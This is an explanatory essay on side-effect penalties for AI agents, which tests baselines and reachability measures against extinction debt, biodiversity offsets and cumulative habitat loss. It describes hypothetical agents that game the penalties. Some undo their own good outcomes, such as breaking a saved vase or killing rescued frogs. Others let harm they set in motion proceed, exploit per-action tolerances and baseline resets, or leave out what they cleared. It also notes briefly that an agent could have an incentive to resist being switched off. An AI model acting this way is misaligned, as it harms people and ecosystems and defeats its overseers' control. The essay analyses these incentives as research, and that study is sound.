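The pond would have turned into a marsh even without the agent, so its loss does not count under the inaction baseline. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline did nearly as well as possible in Sushi.

The inaction baseline caused a different problem in the Vase gridworld. A vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step until the episode ends. With discounted relative reachability, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided it because moving the vase is reversible and so incurs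 no penalty. But the undiscounted version also gives no penalty for felling a forest that could regrow.

An agent with a conservation task could have the same incentive. Suppose a neighbour is about to drain a pond, and the agent earns 50 points for moving the last frogs of their species to safe water. Had it never acted, the frogs would now be extinct. While they live, the agent could make them extinct in one step, so with γ = 0.99 the penalty is (1 − 0.99)/2, or 0.005. This is tiny, but it recurs every year. Once the agent has its 50 points, it gets no reward for keeping the frogs alive and can end the penalty by killing them.

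Doing nothing can also be a harmful default. Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Inaction is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but an agent that takes control of a car on a highway is in danger immediately if it does nothing. An agent responsible for mowing a fen has a similar problem. If it doesn't mow, shrubs spread across the fen, but the agent incurs no penalty because the same thing would have happened under the inaction baseline.

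Krakovna and colleagues instead use the baseline to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, because the agent does not cause the default's bad outcomes. This is reasonable for a bystander, but the agent at the fen has replaced someone who did the mowing, so the old mowing schedule would be a better default there.

Whoever sets the default also needs to do so in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for agents' side effects much as an insurer prices risk, and it writes the "null action" into the contract. The operator then cannot wait to see the charge and pick the comparison that makes it smallest.

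### The state had the agent skipped its last action

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The agent is penalized for taking the vase off the belt only at the step when it does so, so putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

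| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

Researchers still use this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalise inaction or penalise the same action more than once. Under this baseline, the agent in the ecological examples would let the pond silt up and leave the rescued frogs alone.

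The penalty still depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and the coffee inside would spill, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Similarly, suppose an agent keeps a wetland wet by pumping in water every day. The wetland would dry out if the pumping stopped, so the agent could poison the fish for little or no penalty, because they would soon have died anyway.

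### A forest that others are clearing

Suppose other people clear 2% of the remaining forest in a district each year. After 30 years, about 55% of it is left (0.98^30). Now suppose the agent buys the forest at the start and clears the 45% that they would have cleared, at the same pace. The forest is always as large as it would have been had the agent never acted, so the inaction baseline gives a penalty of zero.

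In one sense this is correct, since the agent made no difference to the size of the forest. But the result depends on a forecast of what other people would have done. If a new law would have stopped them after ten years, 82% of the forest would have survived, and the agent is responsible for any loss beyond the other 18%.

Regulators face the same problem with biodiversity offsets, which are gains for nature in one place meant to compensate for losses in another. The usual aim is "no net loss". Maron, Brownlie and colleagues point out in *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* that such goals often don't specify what the loss is measured against. Simmonds et al. (2019) explain that projects often measure it against a scenario in which biodiversity declines even without the development. A developer can then protect a site that would otherwise have deteriorated and count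 the averted loss as a gain. Under absolute no net loss, someone would have to replace any forest the developer cleared.

In a hypothetical example of the declining scenario, a developer clears 10 hectares of forest, and the regulator assumes that all forest shrinks by 2% a year. After 30 years, 5.5 of the 10 hectares would have remained, so the developer has to make up for only 5.5. The developer can do this by protecting 12 hectares elsewhere that would otherwise have shrunk by 5.5. That leaves 12 of the original 22 hectares, the same 55% that the assumed decline would have left.

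If the forest was really shrinking by only 0.4% a year, 19.5 of the 22 hectares would have survived without the trade. With the trade, only 12 hectares remain, because the assumed rate still determines the outcome. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5* (2025) warns that the rate a scheme assumes becomes the reality.

Actual schemes have assumed steep declines. *Locking in loss*, a 2015 study by Maron, Bull and colleagues, examined offset policies across Australia. All the jurisdictions allowed credit for averted losses, but few stated what decline they assumed. The methods for calculating credit implied losses of up to 4.2% a year in the extent or condition of vegetation. On average, the assumed decline was more than five times as steep as recent losses of woody vegetation. A rapid decline in condition could explain the gap, but the methods that treated condition separately did not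 assume one.

Better data would help only if the past is a good guide to the future. *Biodiversity offsetting in dynamic landscapes*, a modelling study of endangered woodland in Queensland, found that the results of offsetting depended heavily on which past period was used to set the assumed rate of clearing. Another option is to require a bonus. South Australia aims for benefits 10% larger than the impact, according to Pannell Discussions. In the invented trade, this would raise the protected area from 12 to 13.2 hectares, and 57% of the forest involved would survive instead of 55%, but most of the assumed decline would still take place.

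A designer who overestimates how much forest others will clear repeats the mistake made in these schemes. Under the inaction baseline, the agent can then clear the extra forest that the designer wrongly expected others to clear, without a penalty.

Baselines can also shift because people forget earlier losses. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so earlier losses drop out of the comparison. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. A starting-state baseline would shift in the same way whenever a new agent replaced an old one. The stepwise baseline shifts with every action, so if habitat is lost through many small clearings, each clearing is compared only with the habitat left by the earlier ones.

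### Species that are already doomed

An extinction debt consists of the species that past damage has doomed but that have not yet died out. Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, described it with a model of species competing in a patchy landscape. For the strongest competitor, the equation is

dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

Here p is the share of all sites that the species occupies, and D is the share that people have permanently destroyed. The species colonises empty sites at rate c and dies out on occupied sites at rate m. The expression in brackets is the share of sites that are intact but empty.

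If c is 0.1 and m is 0.02 per year, the species occupies 80% of an intact landscape and can persist only if people destroy less than 80% of the sites. If they destroy 85% at random, the species still occupies 80% of the surviving sites at first, but it will eventually die out. As it becomes rarer, its rate of decline falls toward m − c(1 − D), or 0.5% a year. In a landscape with 10,000 sites, the species would take about 1,170 years to fall from 1,200 sites to one, although chance events would probably wipe it out sooner.

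If people destroyed 75% of the sites instead, the species would survive on 5% of the landscape. But ten years after the destruction, it would occupy 70% of the surviving sites, compared with 68% in the landscape where it eventually dies out, and a survey could easily miss that difference.

The layout of the destruction matters as much as the total. Loehle points out in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt revisited* that the model treats destroyed sites as scattered among intact ones, so many offspring land on them and die. In his example, a solid block of 30 by 30 sites is destroyed at the centre of a 100 by 100 grid. Only the sites bordering the block lose offspring to it, so the remaining population's breeding success falls by about 0.66%, not by the 9% that the destroyed area would suggest. The model therefore predicts too many extinctions when habitat loss leaves large areas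 untouched.

However, Loehle thinks the model also applies to pollution that lowers breeding success across the whole landscape, and that heavily polluted areas could have large undetected extinction debts. A plantation agent that uses pesticides might therefore add to an extinction debt without clearing any land.

### How long real debts last

Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, combined 385 observations from 43 studies of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants, and found that extinctions lagged behind habitat loss in almost every case. They fitted a model to these data and estimated that a 10 km² remnant of habitat would take 351 years to lose half its bird species, but less than ten years to lose the first. Even in a remnant of 1,000 km², the first extinction would come after about 32 years.

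The longer estimate is quite uncertain. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* (Halley and Pimm, 2023) cites earlier studies in which forest fragments of 1 to 100 km² lost half their species within decades. The paper's own model suggests that small fragments lose many species quickly and the rest slowly. When populations shrink gradually across a whole region, extinctions start slowly and then accelerate. An agent that learned only from the first few years of such a decline would predict too few extinctions.

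Long-lived species tend to have the longest delays. The canton of Zürich has lost more than 90% of its wetlands in 150 years. Jamin and colleagues surveyed 55 of the remaining wetlands and used those that had kept most of their area to predict how many species the others should have. Wetlands that had shrunk a lot had more long-lived specialist plants than their current size would suggest, which may be an extinction debt. Mosses and their relatives showed no such surplus. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports a similar contrast in 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of long-lived specialist plants matched past landscapes better than present ones, but specialist butterflies showed no sign of a debt after about 40 years.

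Some apparent debts may come from poor forecasts. Ecologists often use the rule that larger areas hold more species to estimate how many will go extinct when a habitat shrinks. *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) argues that this method exaggerates extinctions, and notes that the gap between predicted and observed losses led to the idea of an extinction debt. An agent with such a forecast in its model could incur penalties for species that were never going to go extinct. The Swiss study partly avoids this problem by comparing wetlands with one another, but it still assumes that the intact ones have settled at their long-term number of species.

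### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

A stepwise penalty that compares only present states would miss an extinction debt. Just after the agent clears the land, the doomed species is still alive. When the species dies out much later, skipping only the agent's latest action would not have saved it.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. One forecast starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. Both the species and the habitat may look the same today, but the species dies out in only one of the forecasts. For each state x, they replace its current reachability with a weighted average over the forecast:

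RV_x = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_x(k steps ahead)

V_x is the reachability of x at that point in the forecast, and the sum runs over all future steps. If the species dies out T steps ahead, its survival is unreachable from then on, and the average falls by (1 − γ)(γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = γ^T. The table uses one-year steps.

| Loss | Years ahead | Weight with γ = 0.99 | Weight with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
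| First bird species from 10 km² | 10 at most | 0.90 or more | 0.60 or more |
| First bird species from 1,000 km² | 32 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Any loss a century away | 100 | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| Half the bird species from 10 km² | 351 | 0.03 | 0.00000002 |

The rollouts therefore include extinction debt in principle, but discounting removes most of it when the losses happen slowly. If half the birds disappeared within 50 years, which would be consistent with the older studies, the discount weight with γ = 0.99 would be 0.61 instead of 0.03.

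A γ closer to 1 would give distant extinctions more weight. With γ = 0.999, the loss 351 years ahead would have a weight of 0.70. But if the designer used the same γ for reachability, the drop in reachability for a forest that takes 50 years to regrow would shrink from 0.395 to 0.049. The designer would therefore need separate discount factors for how far ahead to look and how much slow recovery matters, which the formulas allow.

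Turner and colleagues used a simpler rollout that compares the two forecasts at a single future step, so it misses any effect that appears later. If that step is 20 years ahead, a species that dies out in year 30 would not affect the penalty.

Rollouts also bring back the problem of the declining default. Suppose the agent permanently clears a patch that others had a 2% chance of clearing each year. In the baseline forecast, the chance that the patch is still standing after k years is 0.98^k. The weighted loss is (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.98γ), or 0.34 with γ = 0.99, so the penalty is about a third of what it would be for a patch that nobody threatened. Exaggerating the threat would lower it further.

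Assuming that the agent does nothing more can also distort the forecast. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. If the plantation agent opens a gate for an hour to rinse a canal, the gate stays open in the forecast, which might then include a drowned forest. They suggest forecasting what the agent would actually do next.

Chance also makes the comparison harder, because a small change can alter which trees fall in a storm decades later. Two simulated forests may therefore differ in many details unrelated to damage. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over weather and other outside disturbances, rather than two particular histories. As of 2021, they knew of no method that did this.

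### When the harm is already under way

Even with a perfect forecast, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent incurs the penalty then. From that point on, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Closing the door would save the vase but would not reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

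Krakovna has also described a car that must accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. The car is approaching a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent already incurred the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerated. Hitting the pedestrian is now the default outcome, so it adds no further penalty, whereas braking would probably incur a new one.

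An extinction debt works in the same way. Suppose that clearing some land will cause a frog species to die out in 60 years unless the agent plants a strip of trees to connect the remaining forest. Planting them lowers the agent's score by 5 points. If β is 30, γ is 0.99 and the model records only whether the frogs are alive, clearing the land incurs a penalty of 30 × 0.99^60 / 2, or about 8 points. Planting the trees afterwards would not recover any of those points, so the agent scores higher by letting the species die out. The long delay leaves time to save the species by restoring its habitat, but the penalty gives the agent no reason to do so.

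The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to plant. Had the agent never acted, the frogs would still be alive in year 60, so their extinction would add 15 points to the penalty every year from then on. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, although they had previously favoured the stepwise one. If the agent's job ends before year 60, the designer would need to add a forecast of the extinction to the penalty at the end of the job.

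This brings back offsetting, which Krakovna proposed to prevent by changing the task reward. The agent would earn points for as long as the task remained done, not just once. In Vase, it would earn a point for every step the vase was intact. The agent that rescued the frogs would earn points every year they were alive, which would easily outweigh the penalty of 0.15 points a year for departing from the baseline. If such a reward is impractical and rewards are rare, the designer could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that after the rescue the comparison would begin with living frogs.

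Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the finished task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other damage. If the frogs' new pond flooded a rare orchid meadow, the yearly points could outweigh the loss of the orchids. Many tasks also have no finished state. A plantation earns money from every harvest, so it is unclear which consequences the reward should protect. Finally, an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

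Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved, and suggest using a map of causes and effects. The agent would have to leave the consequences of the finished task alone but could undo its other effects. The frogs' survival is a consequence of the rescue, so the agent couldn't reverse it, but it could replant a track it had cut to reach the pond. They think this could work for tasks with a clear goal, but how to extend it to a task such as running a plantation is an open question.

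*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses a compromise in which the inaction baseline covers only a limited period. The agent would have a reason to undo recent changes, for example by closing the door behind it, but not old ones, which other people may have come to rely on. Wildlife can come to depend on old changes too. If waterbirds now breed on a reservoir that an agent dug 30 years ago, draining it to restore the field would harm them. But the agent would also have no reason to prevent harm that appears after the period ends. A ten-year period would protect the waterbirds on the reservoir, but the agent would still have no reason to plant trees for the frogs.

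## Why do penalties on single actions miss habitat lost piece by piece?

Since 2000, Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation (EPBC) Act has required anyone planning something that could have a significant impact on a threatened species to refer the plan to the federal government for assessment. *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (2019) measured how much clearing went through this process by combining satellite data on forest and woodland with the distributions of 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities. Between 2000 and 2017, people cleared over 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, and more than 93% of that clearing was never referred for assessment.

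Koalas lost about a million hectares, or 2.3% of their potential habitat. Some less widespread species lost a much larger share. The Mount Cooper striped skink, a lizard, lost 25%, and the southern black-throated finch lost 10%.

*Environment laws have failed to tackle the extinction emergency. Here's the proof*, published in The Conversation, says it is unclear why so few people referred their plans. Some may have decided for themselves that their clearing would have no significant impact, while others may have wanted to avoid the fee or ignored the law. Farming accounted for only 1.3% of referrals, although clearing for pasture was the main cause of habitat loss. The government let 99% of referred projects go ahead, sometimes with conditions.

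Later figures vary with what counts as habitat, but the pattern is the same. WWF-Australia (2020), counting only known or likely habitat, found that people cleared 1.19 million hectares in New South Wales and Queensland between 2004 and 2017, 87.4% of it for farming and without a referral. *Koalas in crisis*, by the Australian Conservation Foundation, a campaign group, estimates that the two states have lost almost 2.3 million hectares of likely koala habitat since 2011 without federal assessment, about 60 times the area approved. An earlier brief from the same group put the loss at 160,529 hectares for 2012–2017, with 9% of it regulated. The newer estimate is about five times as high per year, probably largely because the habitat maps differ.

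The Australian parliament passed major changes to these laws in late 2025, and a new national regulator has since issued its first order to halt deforestation, on a cattle property in north Queensland, according to the Australian Conservation Foundation's *First ever enforcement order halting deforestation welcome*. Such an order can stop one landholder, but most of the 7.7 million hectares were lost in clearings that each looked minor.

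### Small decisions

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, explained such losses with an idea from the economist Alfred Kahn. Kahn's example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Most residents would have preferred to keep it, but each trip they took by car, bus or plane helped to end the service. Odum argued that much environmental damage happens the same way. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of small conversions. Nobody planned this loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes.

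Assessing projects one at a time does not solve this. *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Noble, 2010) describes an area of 1,940 km² in Saskatchewan, Canada, with many rare and endangered natural features. It had about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 km of roads and trails. Only five wells went through a full environmental assessment. All five concluded that the impact was not significant, and none discussed the combined effect.

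Noble distinguishes cumulative effects by how the damage grows. Each step may do as much damage as the last, or more, or the steps may seem harmless until they cross a threshold. The lake that flipped from clear to turbid had a threshold. When a species gradually loses its habitat, each loss usually does more damage than the last, so a penalty has to reflect how much habitat is already gone.

### From habitat to extinction risk

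Eyres, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *LIFE*, provide a measure that does this. LIFE stands for Land-cover change Impacts on Future Extinctions. It estimates how much clearing or restoring a piece of land changes the number of species likely to go extinct over the next 100 years. For each species, the formula is

persistence = (habitat left / original habitat)^0.25

Persistence is the chance that a species avoids extinction, compared with a world without people. Habitat is the part of the species' range that has the habitat type and elevation it needs. Original habitat is the estimated area the species would have if people had never changed the land. Persistence is 1 for a species with all of its original habitat and 0.84 for a species with half of it, an added extinction risk of 0.16.

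Eyres and colleagues applied this to 30,875 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They divided the world's land into cells of about 3.4 km² at the equator and calculated how much each species' persistence would fall if farmers converted a cell to arable land. Adding these changes across species gives the expected number of extinctions. For example, if converting a cell adds 0.1 to the extinction risk of each of ten species, the expected number is one.

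The method relies on strong assumptions. It treats losing half its habitat as about equally dangerous for a naturally rare species and a naturally common one, because species that have always been rare have probably evolved to cope with rarity. It also gives every species the same curve and counts all suitable habitat equally. The scores leave out fragmentation, hunting, invasive species and the delay that creates an extinction debt. They also omit plants and insects, so a beetle found only on a single plot would not affect them.

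In principle, a designer could count a species' persistence as a source of value in the value-difference formula. The penalty would then respond to habitat loss long before the species went extinct.

### A hundred parcels

Suppose a species lives in 100 equal parcels of forest, which make up all of its original habitat, and agents clear them one at a time. In this invented example, the LIFE formula gives these results:

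| Parcels before the clearing | Risk added by the clearing | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.163 |
| 25 | 0.0072 | 0.300 |
| 17 | 0.0097 | 0.368 |
| 16 | 0.0101 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.0257 | 0.553 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 1 |

The last clearing adds about 126 times as much risk as the first. A designer who wants to ignore trivial effects might let an agent take any action that adds less than 0.01 to the risk. Agents could then clear 84 parcels before the rule stopped them, and the species would have a 37% risk of extinction even though no action had broken the rule.

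The tolerance could also allow much larger actions. By the same formula, a koala population that loses 2.3% of its habitat faces at most 0.006 more risk, however much it had already lost. An agent that cleared the whole million hectares in one action would stay within the limit.

An agent can clear the same number of parcels under a penalty without a tolerance. If β is 100 and each cleared parcel earns 1 point, the agent gains from any clearing that adds less than 0.01 to the risk, so it clears 84 parcels. But it incurs about 37 points in penalties, and the designer could prevent the clearing by raising β. At a β of 400, the penalty for even the first parcel would be slightly more than the 1 point earned. With a tolerance, the penalty for each of the 84 clearings is zero, so raising β would not prevent them.

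### When small penalties add up

Judging actions one by one does not have to miss gradual losses. Let F(s) be the total risk of extinction in state s, and let the penalty for each action be the change in F. Over three clearings, the penalties are

[F(s₁) − F(s₀)] + [F(s₂) − F(s₁)] + [F(s₃) − F(s₂)] = F(s₃) − F(s₀)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the difference between the final and starting states. This holds for any number of actions, in any order, by any mix of agents. In the example, the 100 penalties add up to exactly 1, the risk of extinction once all the habitat is gone.

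This also means that a baseline can move with every action without any loss dropping out of the sum, as long as F still measures the remaining habitat against the original 100 parcels.

The sum is exact only if every agent uses the same F and the actual current state, and the penalty counts every change, including improvements. If the penalty ignores gains, as relative reachability does, an agent that fells a parcel, lets it regrow and fells it again is penalised twice for one lost parcel.

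Penalties that add up exactly can still measure harm poorly if F is poorly chosen. The undiscounted reachability penalties for extinctions on the island also added up exactly, but their total could never exceed 1, however many species died out. The LIFE formula avoids this by adding up each species' extinction risk, so a hundred certain extinctions count a hundred times as much as one.

### How losses go missing

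A penalty with a tolerance counts small changes as zero, so the penalties no longer add up to the total loss. Australia's referral test can have the same effect, because landholders who expect no significant impact from a clearing have no duty to refer it. The Biodiversity Council's *We must assess ‘cumulative impacts’ to protect nature* (2023) notes that, according to the federal environment department's advice, losing as little as one hectare can have a significant impact on koalas. Small clearings have still gone uncounted despite this low threshold.

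Out-of-date scores cause a different error. Suppose every agent uses the first parcel's score, 0.0025, and nobody updates it. The recorded total is about 3% too low after ten clearings and 21% too low after 50. After all 100, the recorded total risk is 0.25, even though the species is extinct.

Published LIFE scores can go out of date in this way. Eyres and colleagues released maps in 2025 that describe land cover in 2016, and they recommend using newer data as it becomes available, especially where land is changing fast. They also tested how large an action can be before adding up its cells' scores becomes inaccurate. For South America, sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia, the average error reached 10% at just under 1,000 km². In western Europe and northern Asia, where species have lost less of their habitat, it stayed below 10% up to at least 30,000 km². They consider the maps reasonably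 reliable down to about 0.5 km².

The upper limit matters even if no single agent clears close to 1,000 km². The simulations scattered the cells of a large action at random across a region, much as the clearings of many separate agents might be scattered. If a thousand agents in South America each cleared 10 km², they would clear 10,000 km² in total. Each could truthfully report that its own action was well within the reliable range, even though the combined clearing was far outside it. The limit therefore has to apply to the total area cleared since the last update.

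Resetting the original habitat causes harm because each reset brings a new allowance for added risk. Suppose each new agent treats whatever forest it finds as the original habitat and may add up to 0.05 to the risk. The first agent can clear 18 of 100 parcels, and the second can clear 15 of the remaining 82. After ten agents, only 15 parcels remain and the true risk is 0.38, though no agent exceeded its limit. The same happens if one agent runs for ten seasons and resets the original habitat each season.

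The reset raises the scores of individual actions. With 16 parcels left, clearing one adds 0.010 to the risk when the original habitat is 100 parcels, but 0.016 when the agent treats the 16 as the original. If a tolerance of 0.01 per action were the only rule, resetting after every clearing would stop the agents at 25 parcels instead of 16. Resetting is still dangerous because it erases the record of what earlier agents used up.

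A reachability penalty can also be zero for clearing parcels that could regrow. If every parcel could regrow, and the species survives as long as one is standing, the undiscounted penalty is zero for each of the first 99 clearings, even though the extinction risk under the LIFE formula has reached 0.68 by the 99th. The penalty rises to about 0.5 only at the final clearing, when the species is lost and every state in which it lives becomes unreachable.

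Laws sometimes treat regrown forest as expendable too. According to a Biodiversity Council factsheet on northern Australia (2024), most exemptions from clearing rules were for previously cleared land that people wanted to keep farming. Yet 82% of the cleared regrowth examined had provided suitable habitat for threatened species. A parcel that can recover from clearing still shelters animals now, and another agent may clear the next parcel on the assumption that this one will remain.

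When agents act at the same time, what each one records depends on what it assumes about the others. Suppose a hundred agents clear one parcel each on the same day. If each assumes that the others do nothing, it records 0.0025, and the total is 0.25. If each assumes that the other 99 parcels are already gone, it records 0.316, and the total is 31.6, although only one species has died out. The total is correct only if someone puts the clearings in order and scores each one against the forest left after the earlier ones.

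### If the curve has another shape

These figures all use an exponent of 0.25, which Eyres and colleagues took from earlier studies because nobody knows the true curve. They also tried exponents of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. With an exponent of 1, every parcel adds the same 0.01, so an old score is still accurate. Lower exponents shift more of the risk to the last parcels. The maps highlighted much the same regions with every curve, but the choice of curve makes a large difference to an agent deciding whether to clear one more parcel.

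Ball, Balmford and colleagues (2024), in *A general relationship between extinction risk and carrying capacity*, tried to find the curve by simulation. Carrying capacity is the number of animals that a habitat can sustain. They ran about 5 billion simulations of more than 1,700 model populations, each for 100 years, with varying growth rates, breeding systems and runs of good and bad years. One type of curve, a modified Gompertz curve, fitted all of them closely:

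survival = exp(−exp(a + bK^γ))

K is the carrying capacity, and a, b and γ are constants that depend on the population. (This γ is unrelated to discounting.) The curve is nearly flat while the population is large, drops steeply over a fairly narrow range and then flattens again near zero. The drop was steepest where the risk of extinction was already about 65–75%. The power law with an exponent of 0.25 fitted poorly, partly because its steepest drop is near zero.

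A simple version of this curve, with constants invented for the hundred parcels (a = 3, b = −0.3 and γ = 1), shows how much this matters.

| Parcels left | Risk with the 0.25 curve | Risk with the Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.000006 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.68 | almost exactly 1 |

With the Gompertz curve, a tolerance of 0.01 per clearing stops the agents at 21 parcels, when the risk is only 0.036, which is much better than 0.37. But out-of-date scores are a worse problem than before, because the first parcel's score is practically zero. Agents that kept using it would clear everything and record no harm.

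The tolerance also fails when little habitat is left. With only five parcels remaining, the species will almost certainly die out anyway, so clearing each one adds less than 0.01 to the extinction risk, and an agent could clear all five within the rule. Yet restoring ten parcels around them would cut the risk from 0.99 to 0.20, if the species were still there to spread into them. Unlike a score based only on the present amount of habitat, a reachability penalty could count this loss, because clearing the last five parcels makes a recovered population impossible to reach.

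The evidence for the Gompertz curve comes almost entirely from models, and Ball and colleagues found few real data to test it against. The curve fitted records of isolated bighorn sheep populations less closely than it fitted their simulations, and two further tests, on a fish and on brown bears, used estimates from other models. The curve also relates extinction risk to the number of animals a habitat can support, whereas LIFE uses the share of original habitat that remains. *A general relationship between carrying capacity and extinction risk* (2026), the latest version of the work, reaches the same conclusion about the curve's shape. The position of the steep part matters most to a designer, and it varies from species to species.

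### Fixed baselines and budgets

Measuring against the original habitat would prevent the resets, but someone has to estimate what that habitat was. Eyres and colleagues used a map of the vegetation that would probably grow without people, and they warn that such estimates are poor for many species. If the original habitat was larger than they assume, their formula scores a single clearing too high, unless the estimate is so low that the species appears to have lost nothing. They suggest that scores will be too low, but this is true only in that exceptional case. In their illustration, two species each go from four cells of habitat to three. The one that originally had eight cells loses 0.06 of persistence, and the one that had twelve loses 0.05.

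A fixed baseline therefore mainly improves the running total and does little to make an agent careful about the next parcel. It also leaves the tolerance in place, so agents could still clear 84 parcels.

A cumulative budget addresses both problems by limiting the combined risk from all clearings, however many agents or seasons are involved. If the limit of 0.01 applied to this total, agents could clear only three parcels instead of 84. A limit of 0.05 would allow 18.

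The difficulty is choosing the baseline from which to count losses. Most species in the LIFE study have less habitat than they would without people, and these species have on average 62% of that habitat left. At that level, the formula gives a risk of 0.11, so a budget of 0.05 measured from the original habitat was already exceeded before any agent acted. The designer can then forbid all further clearing, which would rule out most farming in many regions, or start the budget from today, which accepts past losses as normal.

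Pooling species in one budget creates another loophole. A limit of one expected extinction would allow an agent to add an extinction risk of 0.0001 to each of 10,000 species, or to wipe out one species. Preventing the agent from wiping out a species requires a separate limit for each one. A budget could also become a target, as ecologists feared safe catches would in fisheries.

Governments have imposed budgets of this kind. During the Millennium Drought, Australia's federal government capped the total water users could take from the Murray–Darling Basin, a large river system in the south-east. The Biodiversity Council says the cap has not been easy to put into practice, but considers it a crucial safeguard. Water is fairly simple to budget because managers can measure every withdrawal in litres. But a hectare of forest may matter little to koalas and a great deal to a skink, so a habitat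 budget needs maps of every species it covers.

### Who would keep the ledger?

A shared budget needs a ledger, a common record of what everyone has cleared. Before clearing a parcel, an agent would look up the current state of the habitat in the ledger, reserve the parcel so that no one else could clear it at the same time, and receive a score based on the habitat that would be left. Afterwards, the ledger would update everyone's scores.

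An AI company could keep such a record for its own agents, but the record would miss clearing by other companies' agents. Suppose five companies each keep a private ledger that starts from the same 100 parcels and limits risk to 0.05. Each company allows its agents to clear 18 parcels and records a risk of 0.048. Together they clear 90 parcels, and the true risk is 0.44.

The record also has to include clearing by people. A ledger of only the clearing that people referred to Australia's government would have covered about half a million of the 7.7 million hectares. Operators would also have a reason to leave things out, especially as scores rose. Satellites are a better source. Eyres and colleagues suggest linking LIFE to satellite images in near-real time to estimate the effects of clearing and possibly identify who was responsible. But satellites detect the loss of trees better than they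 detect pesticides, hunting or a blocked stream.

A public authority could most plausibly keep the ledger, because it could require operators to report and could check their reports. Noble argues that companies proposing individual projects lack the knowledge, capacity and mandate to assess cumulative effects across a region. He adds that regional authorities don't always have the power to do so either. Odum thought higher levels of government tended to get caught up in their own procedures and leave decisions to lower levels by default. Where a species lives in several countries, no single government could keep the whole ledger.

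Enforcement would matter as much as the record. The Conversation reports that two companies were fined A$200,000 for failing to refer the clearing of half a hectare of a critically endangered ecosystem, while others cleared far larger areas without facing similar action. An agent that learned from experience under those conditions might conclude that large clearings were less likely to be penalized than small ones.

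### The last parcel

Even with a ledger that works perfectly, agents that act late face harsh penalties. With the 0.25 curve, the agent that requests the last parcel receives a penalty 126 times as large as the first agent's for clearing the same amount of forest. Its request is more dangerous only because of what the other agents have already cleared.

Some landholders are already in this position. Ward, Maron and colleagues, in *Half of the habitat of Australia's highly imperilled narrow-range species*, identified 305 Critically Endangered species that each live in fewer than six patches of habitat. About half of this habitat is outside protected areas, including every patch for 39 species. Around 55% of the unprotected habitat could support at least some farming. Some of these species have always had small ranges and others have lost most of theirs, but either way the current owner of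 a patch would bear the cost of keeping it.

A fairer option would be to give every agent the average penalty over all possible orders of clearing. Each of the hundred agents would then have a penalty of 0.01, and the total would still be 1. But an agent deciding about the last parcel would face a penalty of only 0.01, although its decision determines whether the species has any habitat left. A penalty meant to guide decisions has to be high at that point, even if the agent is no more to blame than the others.

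The loss from leaving parcels uncleared can be shared separately. With β at 100 and 1 point of yield per parcel, the 84 agents that cleared their parcels incurred about 37 points of penalties, while the owners of the remaining 16 gave up 16 points of yield. If operators paid these penalties in money, the total would be more than twice the amount needed to compensate the 16 owners. A deduction from an agent's reward raises no money, so the operators would have to pay the compensation themselves.

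A penalty that rises with every clearing could also encourage a rush, because an operator who expects to need land in ten years would face a smaller penalty by clearing it now. Allocating the budget in advance would remove that incentive, because an operator could hold its share without using it. Someone would then have to decide who gets a share and whether those who cleared land before the ledger existed should get less.

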